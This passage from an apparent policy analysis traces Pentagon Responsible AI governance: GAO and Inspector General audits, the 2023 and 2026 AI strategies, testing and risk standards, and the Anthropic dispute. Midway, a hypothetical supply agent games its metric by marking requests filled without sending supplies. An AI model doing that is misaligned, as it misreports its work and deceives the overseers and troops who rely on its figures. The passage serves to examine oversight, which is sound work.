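Both cases assume that users respond to test results. Many people come to trust software by using it, or because their colleagues do. The Department allowed for this in the Pathway, where it wanted operators to reach "justified confidence" in AI partly by becoming familiar with the technology.

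Familiarity can justify confidence if users find out when the software is wrong. A pilot who relies on a program to forecast the weather will know by evening whether it rained, and after 200 flights will have a decent idea of how good the forecasts are, at least for that region and season. An analyst who uses a chatbot to summarize 200 intercepted messages may never learn what the summaries left out, unless someone reads the originals. The analyst will probably grow just as comfortable with the software as the pilot, but with hardly any evidence that it is reliable.

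Good tests may even lead people to use software like the analyst's truck detector less. If a trial shows that the detector finds 95 percent of trucks in the desert but 20 percent in the forest, the right response is to keep using it in the desert and switch it off in the forest.

### What happens when the answer is no

Some systems will fail their tests. If honest testing shows that three of ten systems are too dangerous to field, the Department has avoided three mistakes, but an official who counts fielded systems sees a 30 percent shortfall. By that measure, a program looks worse when its testers get better at finding faults.

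CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division was tasked with "accelerating AI adoption by building trust" through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and with streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. The division can easily justify helping a program pass, but each time it advises against fielding a system, it has to explain why it seems to be working against its own mission.

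The best answer is that refusals protect adoption in the long run. If a targeting program kills friendly troops, commanders may switch off other AI systems, including good ones, so stopping the program beforehand could save years of delay. This is plausible, but the benefit is spread across the whole Department and may never be visible, while one program manager bears the delay this quarter.

Presenting assurance as a way to move faster probably helped it win support inside the Pentagon. A leader who cared mostly about China could support Responsible AI without giving anything up. But on this argument, a leader who comes to believe that testing slows things down has no reason to keep doing it. The better reason to test a targeting program is that it might kill the wrong people, which is true however long the test takes.

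### GAO's audit of October 2026

In 2024 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review how the Department was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO examined the Department's guidance and records, interviewed officials, and surveyed ten components: the five armed services under the Department, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command, and Cyber Command.

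By April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway came out, CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the audit at length. The other 35 are 55 percent of the plan, but in that percentage, appointing a Responsible AI lead counts as much as building a test framework, which is much harder.

The working council, which coordinated the Pentagon's policies on responsible military AI, had stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not meet again until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. The meetings stopped at about the time Hicks told a forum in Washington, on October 29, 2024, that the Pentagon had worked hard to lead the world in responsible policies for military AI (Olay, 2024, *Deputy Defense Secretary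 highlights DOD's commitment to responsible AI use*).

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had faced problems that "would have benefited from collaboration." Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the Pathway. Air Force officials, who were setting up their own oversight, struggled to learn what other components had done. The council still has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it meets, so GAO warned that it could lapse again.

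GAO asked each of the ten components about one AI project, or "use case." The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, mostly while the council was not meeting. GAO updated the case descriptions through March 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main counts.

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
| --- | --- |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |
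| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

The components had made more progress in creating oversight bodies than in writing requirements for those bodies to enforce. Nine had bodies or were setting them up, but in four of the ten projects, nobody had turned the tenets into requirements, the task that could help testers most. Four projects had not identified operational risks, and some of them may have been at an early stage. Even so, the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets place the question of who might be harmed in the planning phase, before development starts.

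A vague requirement matters most in weapons projects. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, noted that three of the projects involved weapons and were meant to see through camouflage and recognize targets.

Two components described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that companies gave it too little information about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of their proprietary models. That makes it hard to meet the Department's own traceability principle.

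GAO stated that the ten projects cannot represent the whole Department. CDAO officials counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so the survey covered less than 3 percent of them. The survey is good evidence that these gaps exist, but it does not show how common they are.

### Three people for ten posts

A 2023 memorandum authorized ten Responsible AI posts in the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. The office had filled three of them by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That is one person for every 126 known use cases. The components do most of the work on individual projects, so these three were supposed to support everyone examining the systems rather than examine every system themselves.

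Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the CDAO was restructuring. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering on August 14, 2025, the day GAO's survey closed. Until then, its chief had reported directly to the deputy secretary. Feinberg wrote that the change would bring AI strategy, development and use under one leader, connect research more closely with operations, and "accelerate capability delivery."

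The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion." Jack Shanahan, who had run the JAIC, said that whatever the intent, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." Supporters thought it would create "a powerful innovation engine that can deliver AI superiority from laboratory to battlefield."

Both could be right, since they were talking about different parts of the job. Working beside the Pentagon's researchers may well help an office build AI tools, but an office that has to persuade the Army, Navy and Air Force to follow common rules needs a powerful sponsor, and the under secretary is one level further from the top. The Defense Innovation Unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly thought this had "impeded its influence." In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, Congress required the Unit's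 director to report directly to the Secretary.

The trouble began before the reorganization. The council had stopped meeting months earlier, and it started meeting again in the month of the reorganization. The staffing problem is easier to connect to the reorganization, which officials gave as a reason for not expecting to hire.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. The Department agreed to both recommendations in an email. GAO lists them as open, with no completion date.

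The Department has not always acted quickly on recommendations it agreed with. GAO had earlier asked the CDAO for a timeline for defining and identifying the Department's AI workforce, and the Department partly agreed. In August 2024, the Department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. As of September 2025, it had sent GAO nothing further. In the new audit, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and on collaboration.

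Some related work has continued. CDAO officials described policy "sandboxes," in which several agencies compare real AI projects with existing policy to look for gaps and safety problems. Another branch of the CDAO planned to collect lessons from using Responsible AI tools across the Department. Those lessons could help fill the gap GAO had found in April 2026 in what the Pentagon learns from its AI purchases.

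### Whether it made anything faster

Five years after Hicks's memorandum, there is no good public measurement of whether Responsible AI sped up adoption. Hicks had asked for metrics in the Pathway "as applicable." The figures in GAO's audit count posts, meetings, committees and finished tasks. They do not measure whether any system reached troops sooner, earned more of their trust, or failed less often. The Defense Innovation Unit measured the hours spent on its worksheets but not the time they saved.

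Rogelberg (2026) reported in June, in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, that adoption was still under 50 percent despite that increase, which would mean almost 19 times as much use as at the start. The percentage depends heavily on how small the starting figure was. But if use rose anywhere near that much around the time the Responsible AI Division had three people, the division's work was probably not the main cause. More likely, leaders told people to use AI and gave them access to it. Under the January 2026 strategy, which also changed what "Responsible AI" meant, the Department is to measure how new AI affects its missions, which would be more informative than counting users.

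The Department could test the claim about speed by recording when each of its 378 projects began, what assurance work it involved, when troops received the system, how much they used it and which faults appeared later. Analysts would have to compare projects with similar risks, because riskier projects need more testing and would take longer anyway, which would make assurance look slow even if it helped. To group projects by risk, they would need something like the taxonomy that the Defense Innovation Board asked for in 2019.

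## The 2023 adoption strategy and its 2026 successor

In the 2022 Pathway, the Department expected assurance to create trust, and trust to speed up adoption. The adoption strategy that Kathleen Hicks published on November 2, 2023 partly reversed this reasoning by treating fast deployment as a way to make AI safer, because users find faults that developers can correct in the next release. In a new strategy in January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth kept the emphasis on learning from use but also declared slowness the greater risk.

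### Learning by doing

The Department of Defense called its 2023 approach "agile," a commercial software term for releasing an early version, watching people use it and improving it in small steps. The department expected deployment speeds "measured in hours or days, not months or years." A team might start with something simpler than users had asked for. For example, if a headquarters wanted software that recommends decisions, developers could first deliver a dashboard of the current situation, which would help the staff work out what they needed from the full product.

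For the truck detector, the cycle might start when one group of analysts receives a basic version. They report that it misses trucks under trees. Imagery experts confirm the misses, testers measure how common they are, and the developers retrain the model on forest photographs. The testers compare the new version with the old one, the analysts receive the new version, and the cycle starts again.

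In this cycle, the Department wanted test experts to exchange feedback with developers, users and subject specialists, which it said would make AI "more stable, secure, ethical, and trustworthy." This improved on the 2018 summary, which had left testers' role unclear. But the 2023 strategy gives testers no power to halt a release. It promises "wide-scale adoption" to products that succeed "after rigorous testing," so testing is a condition for spreading a product across the force, but not clearly for first using it.

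The strategy also doesn't explain how rigorous testing could fit into hours or days. Automated tests might be enough for a small update to office software. A new targeting system would take much longer to test, and it would still have to go through operational testing and follow Directive 3000.09, because the strategy did not cancel either requirement.

The Department stated its approach to risk most directly on page 6 of the 2023 strategy, where it said it would manage risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment powered by campaigns of learning." The preceding sentence is about "technical vulnerabilities" that come with wider use of AI, but the following one credits the same method with sustaining quality and stability, reducing unintended bias and giving users justified confidence. It is therefore hard to read the passage as describing only the quick patching of security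 holes, which is ordinary good practice.

### The pyramid and the page on risk

On page 7 the Department drew an "AI Hierarchy of Needs," a pyramid with good data at the bottom, analytics and metrics in the middle and Responsible AI at the top. The order makes sense because an ethics review cannot fix a detector trained on mislabeled photographs. An appendix lists questions for the owners of each dataset, including whether anyone could have "poisoned" the data and whether the amount of error is "tolerable for the specified purpose." These are good questions for testers too, although the Department left the owners to decide how much error was tolerable.

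The Department called processes for testing, evaluation, validation and verification "imperative for Responsible AI" and said they support the pyramid. A hurried team could still misread the diagram as a schedule and leave Responsible AI until last. That would be a mistake by the Department's own definition of Responsible AI, which covers design and development as well as use.

Page 16 has the heading "Risk management." The risks it names are:

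- difficulty in planning budgets for a technology that changes unpredictably
- failure to carry out the strategy itself
- competitors fielding the same kinds of AI
- theft and exploitation of American technology
- harm to privacy and civil liberties
- unintended bias that spreads from one system to others

The page's discussion of risks from the Department's own AI is mostly about money, rivals and privacy. It does not name accidents, attacks on the wrong target or software that its operators cannot stop, although it ends with a commitment to the Pathway and the five ethical principles, which cover some of these dangers.

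Auditors had criticized the 2018 strategy for listing risks without responses. The 2023 strategy includes responses, and the main one is again the release cycle: "Each iteration or release cycle will incrementally reduce risk." After retraining, this is true only if someone repeats the old tests as well as running the new ones.

### Generative AI in 2023

The Department had an early chance to apply its theory to chatbots, a technology it did not understand well. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Two months later John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said "No" to the idea, which he described as "taking a knee for six months," according to Demarest (2023) in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*.

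In August 2023 Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to find uses for generative AI across the Department and work out what safeguards it needed. When she presented the adoption strategy that November, she told reporters that most commercial language models were not yet mature enough to meet the ethical principles in operations. She also said that the Department had found more than 180 possible supervised uses for generative AI, such as debugging software. The task force finished its work in December 2024, and the CDAO followed it with a unit for running pilot projects.

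The Department searched for uses quickly but held back from the dangerous ones. This was sensible and in line with the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 advice to sort AI by risk. It was not continuous deployment, though, because officials had forecast that the models would be too unreliable for operations.

### Where continuous deployment works

The theory is stronger than its critics might expect. Testers cannot think of every combination of terrain, weather and camouflage, and thousands of users will encounter some that the testers missed. A slow release schedule also prolongs the harm from known faults. If people use a program 10,000 times a day and it fails once in 1,000 uses, it fails ten times a day. A team that can release a fix in two days will see about 20 failures, while one that releases software every six months may see 1,800.

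Frequent releases also give an organization practice. In written testimony to a Senate committee, Pahlka (2024) argued that the results of AI in government would depend mainly on "how much or how little capacity and competency" agencies have to deploy it thoughtfully. On this view, heavy constraints could still produce bad outcomes, and so could rushing. An office that has corrected and reissued its software 30 times has probably built more of that competence than one that has spent the same period writing a plan, provided its staff have the time and skill to learn from each release.

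This approach works best when failures are frequent, visible, minor and reversible. For example, when software that orders spare parts sends the wrong one, the mechanic complains the same day, the unit returns the part, and the developers have a clear case to work from.

The formula for failure-free trials can be used to estimate how many uses in the field are likely to reveal a fault. A fault that occurs once in ten uses has a 95 percent chance of appearing within 29 uses, while one that occurs once in 100,000 uses needs about 300,000 for the same chance. How long that takes depends on how many people use the system. The last column below assumes that a tool is open to all of the Pentagon's three million personnel and that one in ten use it once a day.

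| How often the fault occurs | Uses for a 95% chance of seeing it | One unit, 20 uses a day | Department-wide tool, 300,000 uses a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 days | 8 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 41 years | 1 day |

This is why the method suits large software companies and could suit a chatbot used for office work across the Department. It is very poorly suited to a weapon that one unit fires 20 times a year.

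The table also assumes that users notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, each waiting time becomes about ten times as long. The rarest fault would then take ten days to show up in the Department-wide tool, which is still tolerable, and four centuries in the single unit. Users can easily notice a wrong spare part but not a summary that leaves out the one important message in a batch.

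### Faults that experience reveals too late

Some faults appear only in war. If a new kind of enemy jamming would confuse a drone's software, 300,000 peacetime flights without that jamming provide no evidence of how the drone would perform against it. The Department would discover the fault on the first day of fighting, when it does the most harm. Testers can try to imitate the jamming beforehand, but the Department would then be relying on forecasts again instead of feedback from use.

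Other faults strike many units at once because they all run the same model. If 500 drones each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a mission, the commander will lose about five per mission and can plan for that. If the drones instead share a model, and the enemy uses a camouflage pattern that fools it on 1 percent of missions, the average is still five failures per mission, but all 500 drones fail together on those missions and none fail on the rest. After a long run of successes, the commander would underestimate the risk.

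Fast updates can add to this danger, since a bad update can reach the whole fleet before anyone notices. Sending an update to ten drones first would reveal obvious faults while only those drones were affected, but it would not reveal a weakness to a type of camouflage the enemy has not used yet.

Some failures cannot be reversed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command produced and ranked about 1,000 targets with the help of Anthropic's Claude, which it used through the Maven Smart System. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 100, such software would have misidentified about ten targets that day, before even a team that corrected faults in 24 hours could have sent out a fix. The same rate over the campaign's 13,000 strikes would mean 130 wrong targets, though people may catch some of the errors before a strike.

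War also provides the best argument for fast updates. An enemy will study a model and look for ways to fool it, so even a well-tested model gets worse over time if it never changes. Being able to correct software in hours therefore makes troops safer. But a correction made after an attack only protects them from later attacks of the same kind, so they still need testing to help them survive the first one.

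### What the Inspector General found in 2024

Learning from deployment requires someone to collect the results and judge whether they are improving. The Department left much of this for later, promising in the 2023 strategy "outcomes-based performance indicators" and further guidance from the CDAO on carrying it out.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s ...* (2024) found that this guidance was still a draft in June 2024, seven months after the strategy came out. CDAO officials said the strategy had taken longer than expected. An implementation working group had met twice that spring, with people from 44 organizations, and was still preparing its measures of progress.

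The Department's basic AI policy was even later. The deputy secretary had ordered that a charter setting out the CDAO's responsibilities be completed by June 1, 2022. Two years after that deadline, the charter and its accompanying instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff to publish policies.

Because of this gap, the CDAO and the chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about who was in charge of it. The Inspector General also found more than 60 official documents that still assigned duties to the JAIC and three other organizations that had merged into the CDAO in 2022, so someone looking up who was responsible for a task could find an office that no longer existed. The draft policies dealt with only six of these documents.

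The CDAO disputed part of this. John Turner, its acting deputy chief for policy, replied that the signed strategy already gave the office authority to act and that the working group had been following the guidance for months. His letter dates the guidance to March 2023, eight months before the strategy was published, but he probably meant March 2024. He accepted as "credible" the claim that the Department might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but he blamed its divided structure more than any lack of a plan.

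The CDAO gave the Inspector General the finished guidance before the report appeared in November 2024, so the Inspector General closed that recommendation but left the one on the charter and instruction open. The department meant to manage risk by learning quickly, yet it took most of a year to settle how it would measure whether its strategy was working. The delays do not prove that any AI project learned less than it could have, because individual teams can run good feedback cycles without a central plan.

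### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War (2026) issued its new AI strategy on January 9 as a six-page memorandum signed by Hegseth. In it, he directs the Department to become an "AI-first" force and sets up seven "pace-setting projects," each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. They range from GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to all personnel, to Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

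Under the heading "Speed Wins," Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Neither the 2018 nor the 2023 strategy contains such a ranking. Officials choosing between a deadline and a test plan could quote either of those strategies in support of both, but Hegseth's statement favored the deadline.

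Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users "within 30 days of public release," and made this "a primary procurement criterion." The deadline is longer than the "hours or days" of 2023 but much firmer, because a company that cannot meet it may lose the contract.

There is a serious safety argument for the rule. Hegseth wrote that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day," so holding back a new one can leave troops with a worse one. If the old model makes a serious error in 2 percent of its answers and the new one in 1 percent, an organization that gets 10,000 answers a day receives 100 extra errors for each day it waits, or about 12,000 over four months of testing. But the Department needs some testing to know that the new model is better at its own work. If the new model's error rate is 4 percent on military logistics, updating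 adds 200 errors a day.

Frequent replacement also interrupts learning from use, because the count of uses restarts with each new model. If a successor arrives every two months, a model must be used at least 5,000 times a day to reach 300,000 uses, which is enough to reveal a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

The memorandum's passage on "blockers" is the most important one for testers, but it is ambiguous. Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers to" several things, including data sharing, authorizations to operate, and "test and evaluation and certification." Read literally, this could mean removing whatever prevents testers from doing their work, such as a shortage of ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," and the word "other" implies that testing is one of those policies. This reading fits better with the rest of the passage,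 in which Hegseth told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war." It also fits with his cut to DOT&E eight months earlier.

He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering and has authority to "waive non-statutory requirements." On its face, that authority covers the ethical principles, Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 manual on testing AI, which are all the Department's own policies, except where they repeat a law. The board could not waive DOT&E's legal duties or the law of war. The memorandum does not require the board to include a tester, publish its waivers or replace a waived test with another safeguard.

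Waivers can be reasonable. A rule written for aircraft can be pointless for a translation program, and someone should be able to say so quickly. A good board would ask what risk the rule was meant to control and how the program would control that risk without it.

### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

The sentence about alignment has attracted attention because AI researchers use the word to describe whether a system pursues the goals people intend. On that reading, Hegseth was telling the Department to accept AI systems whose goals might not quite match its own, because waiting for better-aligned ones would be more dangerous.

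The memorandum does not define "alignment," and "imperfect alignment" could have the innocent meaning that some offices have not finished coordinating with one another. Elsewhere in it, Hegseth used "aligned" and "aligns" for agreement between policies, as when he told the CDAO to make existing guidance match his directives. The Department had also strongly emphasized building consensus in its 2023 strategy, so an official who disliked that approach might well have complained about it in these words.

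The technical reading is still more likely, because the sentence is about the risks of moving quickly with AI, the memorandum is largely about commercial models, and the companies that make those models commonly use the word "alignment". The word could also refer loosely to any mismatch between what a model does and what its users want, including ordinary mistakes.

Five months later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) used more exact terms. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives," which is close to what researchers mean by "alignment," a word the memorandum does not use. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

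The distinction matters for learning from use. An AI agent that manages supplies, if ordered to reduce the number of unfilled requests, might mark requests as filled without sending the supplies. It could run without crashing while its figures improved every week and its usage statistics looked excellent. A feedback cycle that depends on those figures would reward the fault. Users in the field would eventually notice that their supplies had not arrived, but an equivalent fault in an intelligence program could go undetected for much longer.

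Hegseth's ranking also applies to every use of AI. It is easy to defend for a program that drafts emails, where a month's delay does some harm and an odd answer does very little. For an agent that helps carry out attacks, a month's delay may do less harm than a single serious error, at least in peacetime. The 2019 idea of sorting AI by risk would have let Hegseth rank speed first for GenAI.mil and assurance first for parts of Agent Network.

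### A new meaning for Responsible AI

Hegseth titled his section on Responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." In it he ruled out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers or with "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and ordered "any lawful use" language added to the Department's AI contracts within 180 days (by July 8, 2026).

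Hicks had used the term for a process covering design, testing, training and monitoring. Hegseth's section includes none of these. He did not revoke the five ethical principles or the Pathway, and GAO still judged the Department by them in an audit published in October 2026. A benchmark for truthful answers could help testers if it measures factual accuracy. But Hegseth made objectivity and fast delivery primary criteria for buying models, and did not include reliability among them.

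The demand for unrestricted lawful use led to a break with Anthropic, whose Claude had been the first leading commercial model on the government's classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision ...*, reports that the company objected to two possible uses, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that attack without human intervention. In February 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries, and it effectively bars defense contractors from doing business with the company.

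The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a commander who depends on a model needs to know that its maker will not restrict or disable it during an operation. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide what the armed forces may do. In NSPM-11, the White House later required contracts to rule out such interference. But "lawful" is a low standard for a new technology, because a legal use can still be beyond what a model does reliably, and the company that built the model may be the first to know.

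The dispute also worked against Hegseth's aim of having the newest models, since it cut the Department off from a leading supplier. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer, finding the Pentagon's actions retaliatory. In September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case. Seventeen former officials asked the full appeals court in October to rehear that case. They included Avril Haines, who had argued in 2020 that testing speeds adoption. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

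### What continued and what changed

The January memorandum has much in common with the 2023 strategy. Both documents favor small teams, early versions, rapid feedback and commercial products, and both treat existing rules as an obstacle to good work. Hegseth's hope of "gathering feedback within days not years" is similar to the approach in Hicks's text. The documents differ most in how they treat testing and risk.

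| Point | 2023 strategy | January 2026 memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers | Part of the feedback cycle | Testing appears in the passage on "blockers" |
| The Department's own rules | "risk-adjusted, streamlined, and data-driven" | A board can waive them |
| Speed against risk | No ranking | Slowness is the greater risk |
| Responsible AI | Use of AI in line with the five ethical principles | Objective models without vendors' limits on lawful use |
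| Measures of progress | Indicators to be agreed later | Deployment speed, usage and effect on missions |

The new measures are more specific than anything in the 2023 strategy, and mission impact is worth measuring. But Hegseth wanted future funding decisions to rest mainly on usage and mission impact, and a popular system with a rare, serious fault would do well on both until the fault appeared.

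Hicks wanted to manage risk through continuous deployment. Hegseth kept continuous deployment but asked people to accept more of the risk. His position is more candid about the tradeoff between speed and risk, but it would be easier to defend if the memorandum had included a way to measure the accepted risk.

### Defenders and critics

Officials defended the strategy as a way to win. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth used a betting metaphor to describe the Department's commitment, saying it was "pushing all of our chips in."

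Kane and Chaudhry agreed that many of the barriers were "long overdue for removal," but criticized the Department for not following their removal with the staff, policies and evaluation capacity that wide adoption needs. They also reported that the Department had missed its own six-month deadline, in July, for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and, as of August, had said nothing about their status. Missing such a deadline is not unusual for the Pentagon, but the demonstrations were the strategy's own test of whether removing barriers had produced useful systems, and nobody outside the Department can judge that without the results.

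Congress wanted both speed and oversight. According to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committee versions of the defense act for fiscal 2026 directed the Secretary to integrate commercial AI and to develop governance frameworks and teams for assessing models. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for fiscal 2027, urging the Department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons while requiring human supervision, a way to stop each system, and specific test criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

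The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Learning by deployment needs such a record so that units can find out about faults that others have discovered. But the committee gave DOT&E the job of making sure these systems work against adaptive enemies in a year when the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds.

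The White House also called for both speed and assurance in NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5. The memorandum calls for the most advanced models "without delay" and for "rigorous" testing. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and 120 days to submit standard test methods with the intelligence agencies. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry objected that the memorandum named no office responsible for assurance and no funding. Their objection is slightly too harsh, because the memorandum does say who must write the test methods, though not who will run the tests.

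Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first." The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Two former officials were more positive in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off." Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" from the Biden policy it replaced, but doubted that the administration would carry out its accountability provisions.

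Nguyen's description fits the president's directive, NSPM-11, much better than it fits Hegseth's memorandum, which makes the tradeoff explicit. NSPM-11 also orders the Pentagon to make its policies consistent with it. To comply, the Pentagon would have to revise the memorandum's sentence on imperfect alignment, or at least explain how that sentence fits with a requirement that every system be steerable and controllable.

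### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon has spent the autumn speeding up approvals. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software," which sets procedures for developing software with AI's help, took effect on September 8. On October 23 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to shorten the security approval of vendors' software. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army plans to use leading AI models for some of the security testing. If the models find real weaknesses quickly, the Army will save time without losing evidence about the software's security. It will first need to know how many weaknesses the models miss, which testers can measure by planting known ones.

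Hegseth has also extended his approach from software to organization. On September 30 he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a November 30 memorandum set a January 7 deadline for nominating the commander and a date of October 1, 2027 for initial capability. Creating the command requires legislation, but its planners wrote that if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The milestones Vincent lists cover personnel, legal powers and guidance to the forces. None concerns testing, though a one-page timetable for setting up a headquarters might omit it anyway.

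## What "AI safety" meant in these documents

In its 2018 strategy, the Department promised to lead in "AI safety" but did not define the term. It already had a definition of safety for aircraft, missiles and everything else it builds, while AI researchers were using "AI safety" for a different set of technical problems. A system can do well under one meaning and badly under the other, so it was hard to tell what the Department had promised.

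### Safety in military engineering

Military engineers take their definition of safety from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard also known as MIL-STD-882E, which program offices can write into contracts. It defines safety as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness," or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The standard is concerned with mishaps, which are unintentional, so it counts a missile exploding in its launcher but not one killing the enemy soldiers it was aimed at.

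No weapon is completely free of such conditions, so engineers rate each hazard by its severity and its probability. The worst severity category, "catastrophic," covers any hazard that could cause at least one death, one permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million. Because no category is higher, a hazard that could kill one mechanic gets the same severity rating as one that could kill 10,000 people.

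Suppose the Army buys 100 driverless supply trucks whose camera software sometimes misses a soldier on the road at night. A truck could kill the soldier, so the severity is catastrophic. If soldiers step into each truck's path 20 times during its life, and the software misses one soldier in 1,000, each truck has about a 2 percent chance of hitting someone, and the Army should expect about two such accidents across the fleet. On the standard's example scale, a chance from 1 percent up to 10 percent is "probable." A hazard that is both catastrophic and probable is rated High, the worst of four risk levels.

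The engineers then look for a remedy. The most effective kind removes the hazard, for example by keeping people off the trucks' roads. If they can't do that, they might add a separate radar brake that stops the truck in 99 of every 100 cases the cameras miss. That cuts the chance to about 0.02 percent per truck, which is "remote," and the risk falls to Serious. To lower the risk to Medium with the brake alone, they would have to get the chance below one in a million, so the brake could fail in no more than about one of every 20,000 such cases.

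Driving at walking pace at night would be easier, but supplies would arrive later. If the worst likely result at that speed is an injury that keeps a soldier off work for a few days, the severity drops to "marginal," and with the radar brake the risk is Medium. Warning soldiers to stay off the road is the weakest remedy, and the Department of Defense advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective gear for hazards this severe.

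Before anyone is exposed to the remaining risk, an official with the proper authority has to accept it. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the troops also has to agree. The standard therefore allows fast but risky choices. It defines system safety as achieving acceptable risk within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost. An official can decide that late supplies are worse than a Serious risk, but has to record the decision. None of the Department's AI strategies includes a comparable scale or requires anyone to formally accept the risk.

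### More rigor for more autonomy

The 2 percent estimate depends on a miss rate that testers may not be able to measure. In the standard, the Department of Defense called estimating the failure probability of a software function "difficult at best." For software, engineers instead consider how bad a mishap could be and how much control the software has. The table shows what they have to do when a mishap could kill someone.

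| What the software does | Example in the truck | Required work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts with no chance for anything to intervene | Steers and brakes without a backup | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard | Steers, with a separate radar brake | The same |
| Needs a person or another system to complete its commands, and has redundant safeguards | Proposes each move for a remote driver to approve | The same, without the code analysis |
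| Supplies information that people use in decisions | Displays the condition of the road | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |

If a program skips this work for software in either of the first two rows, the software's contribution to risk counts as High. The program manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk.

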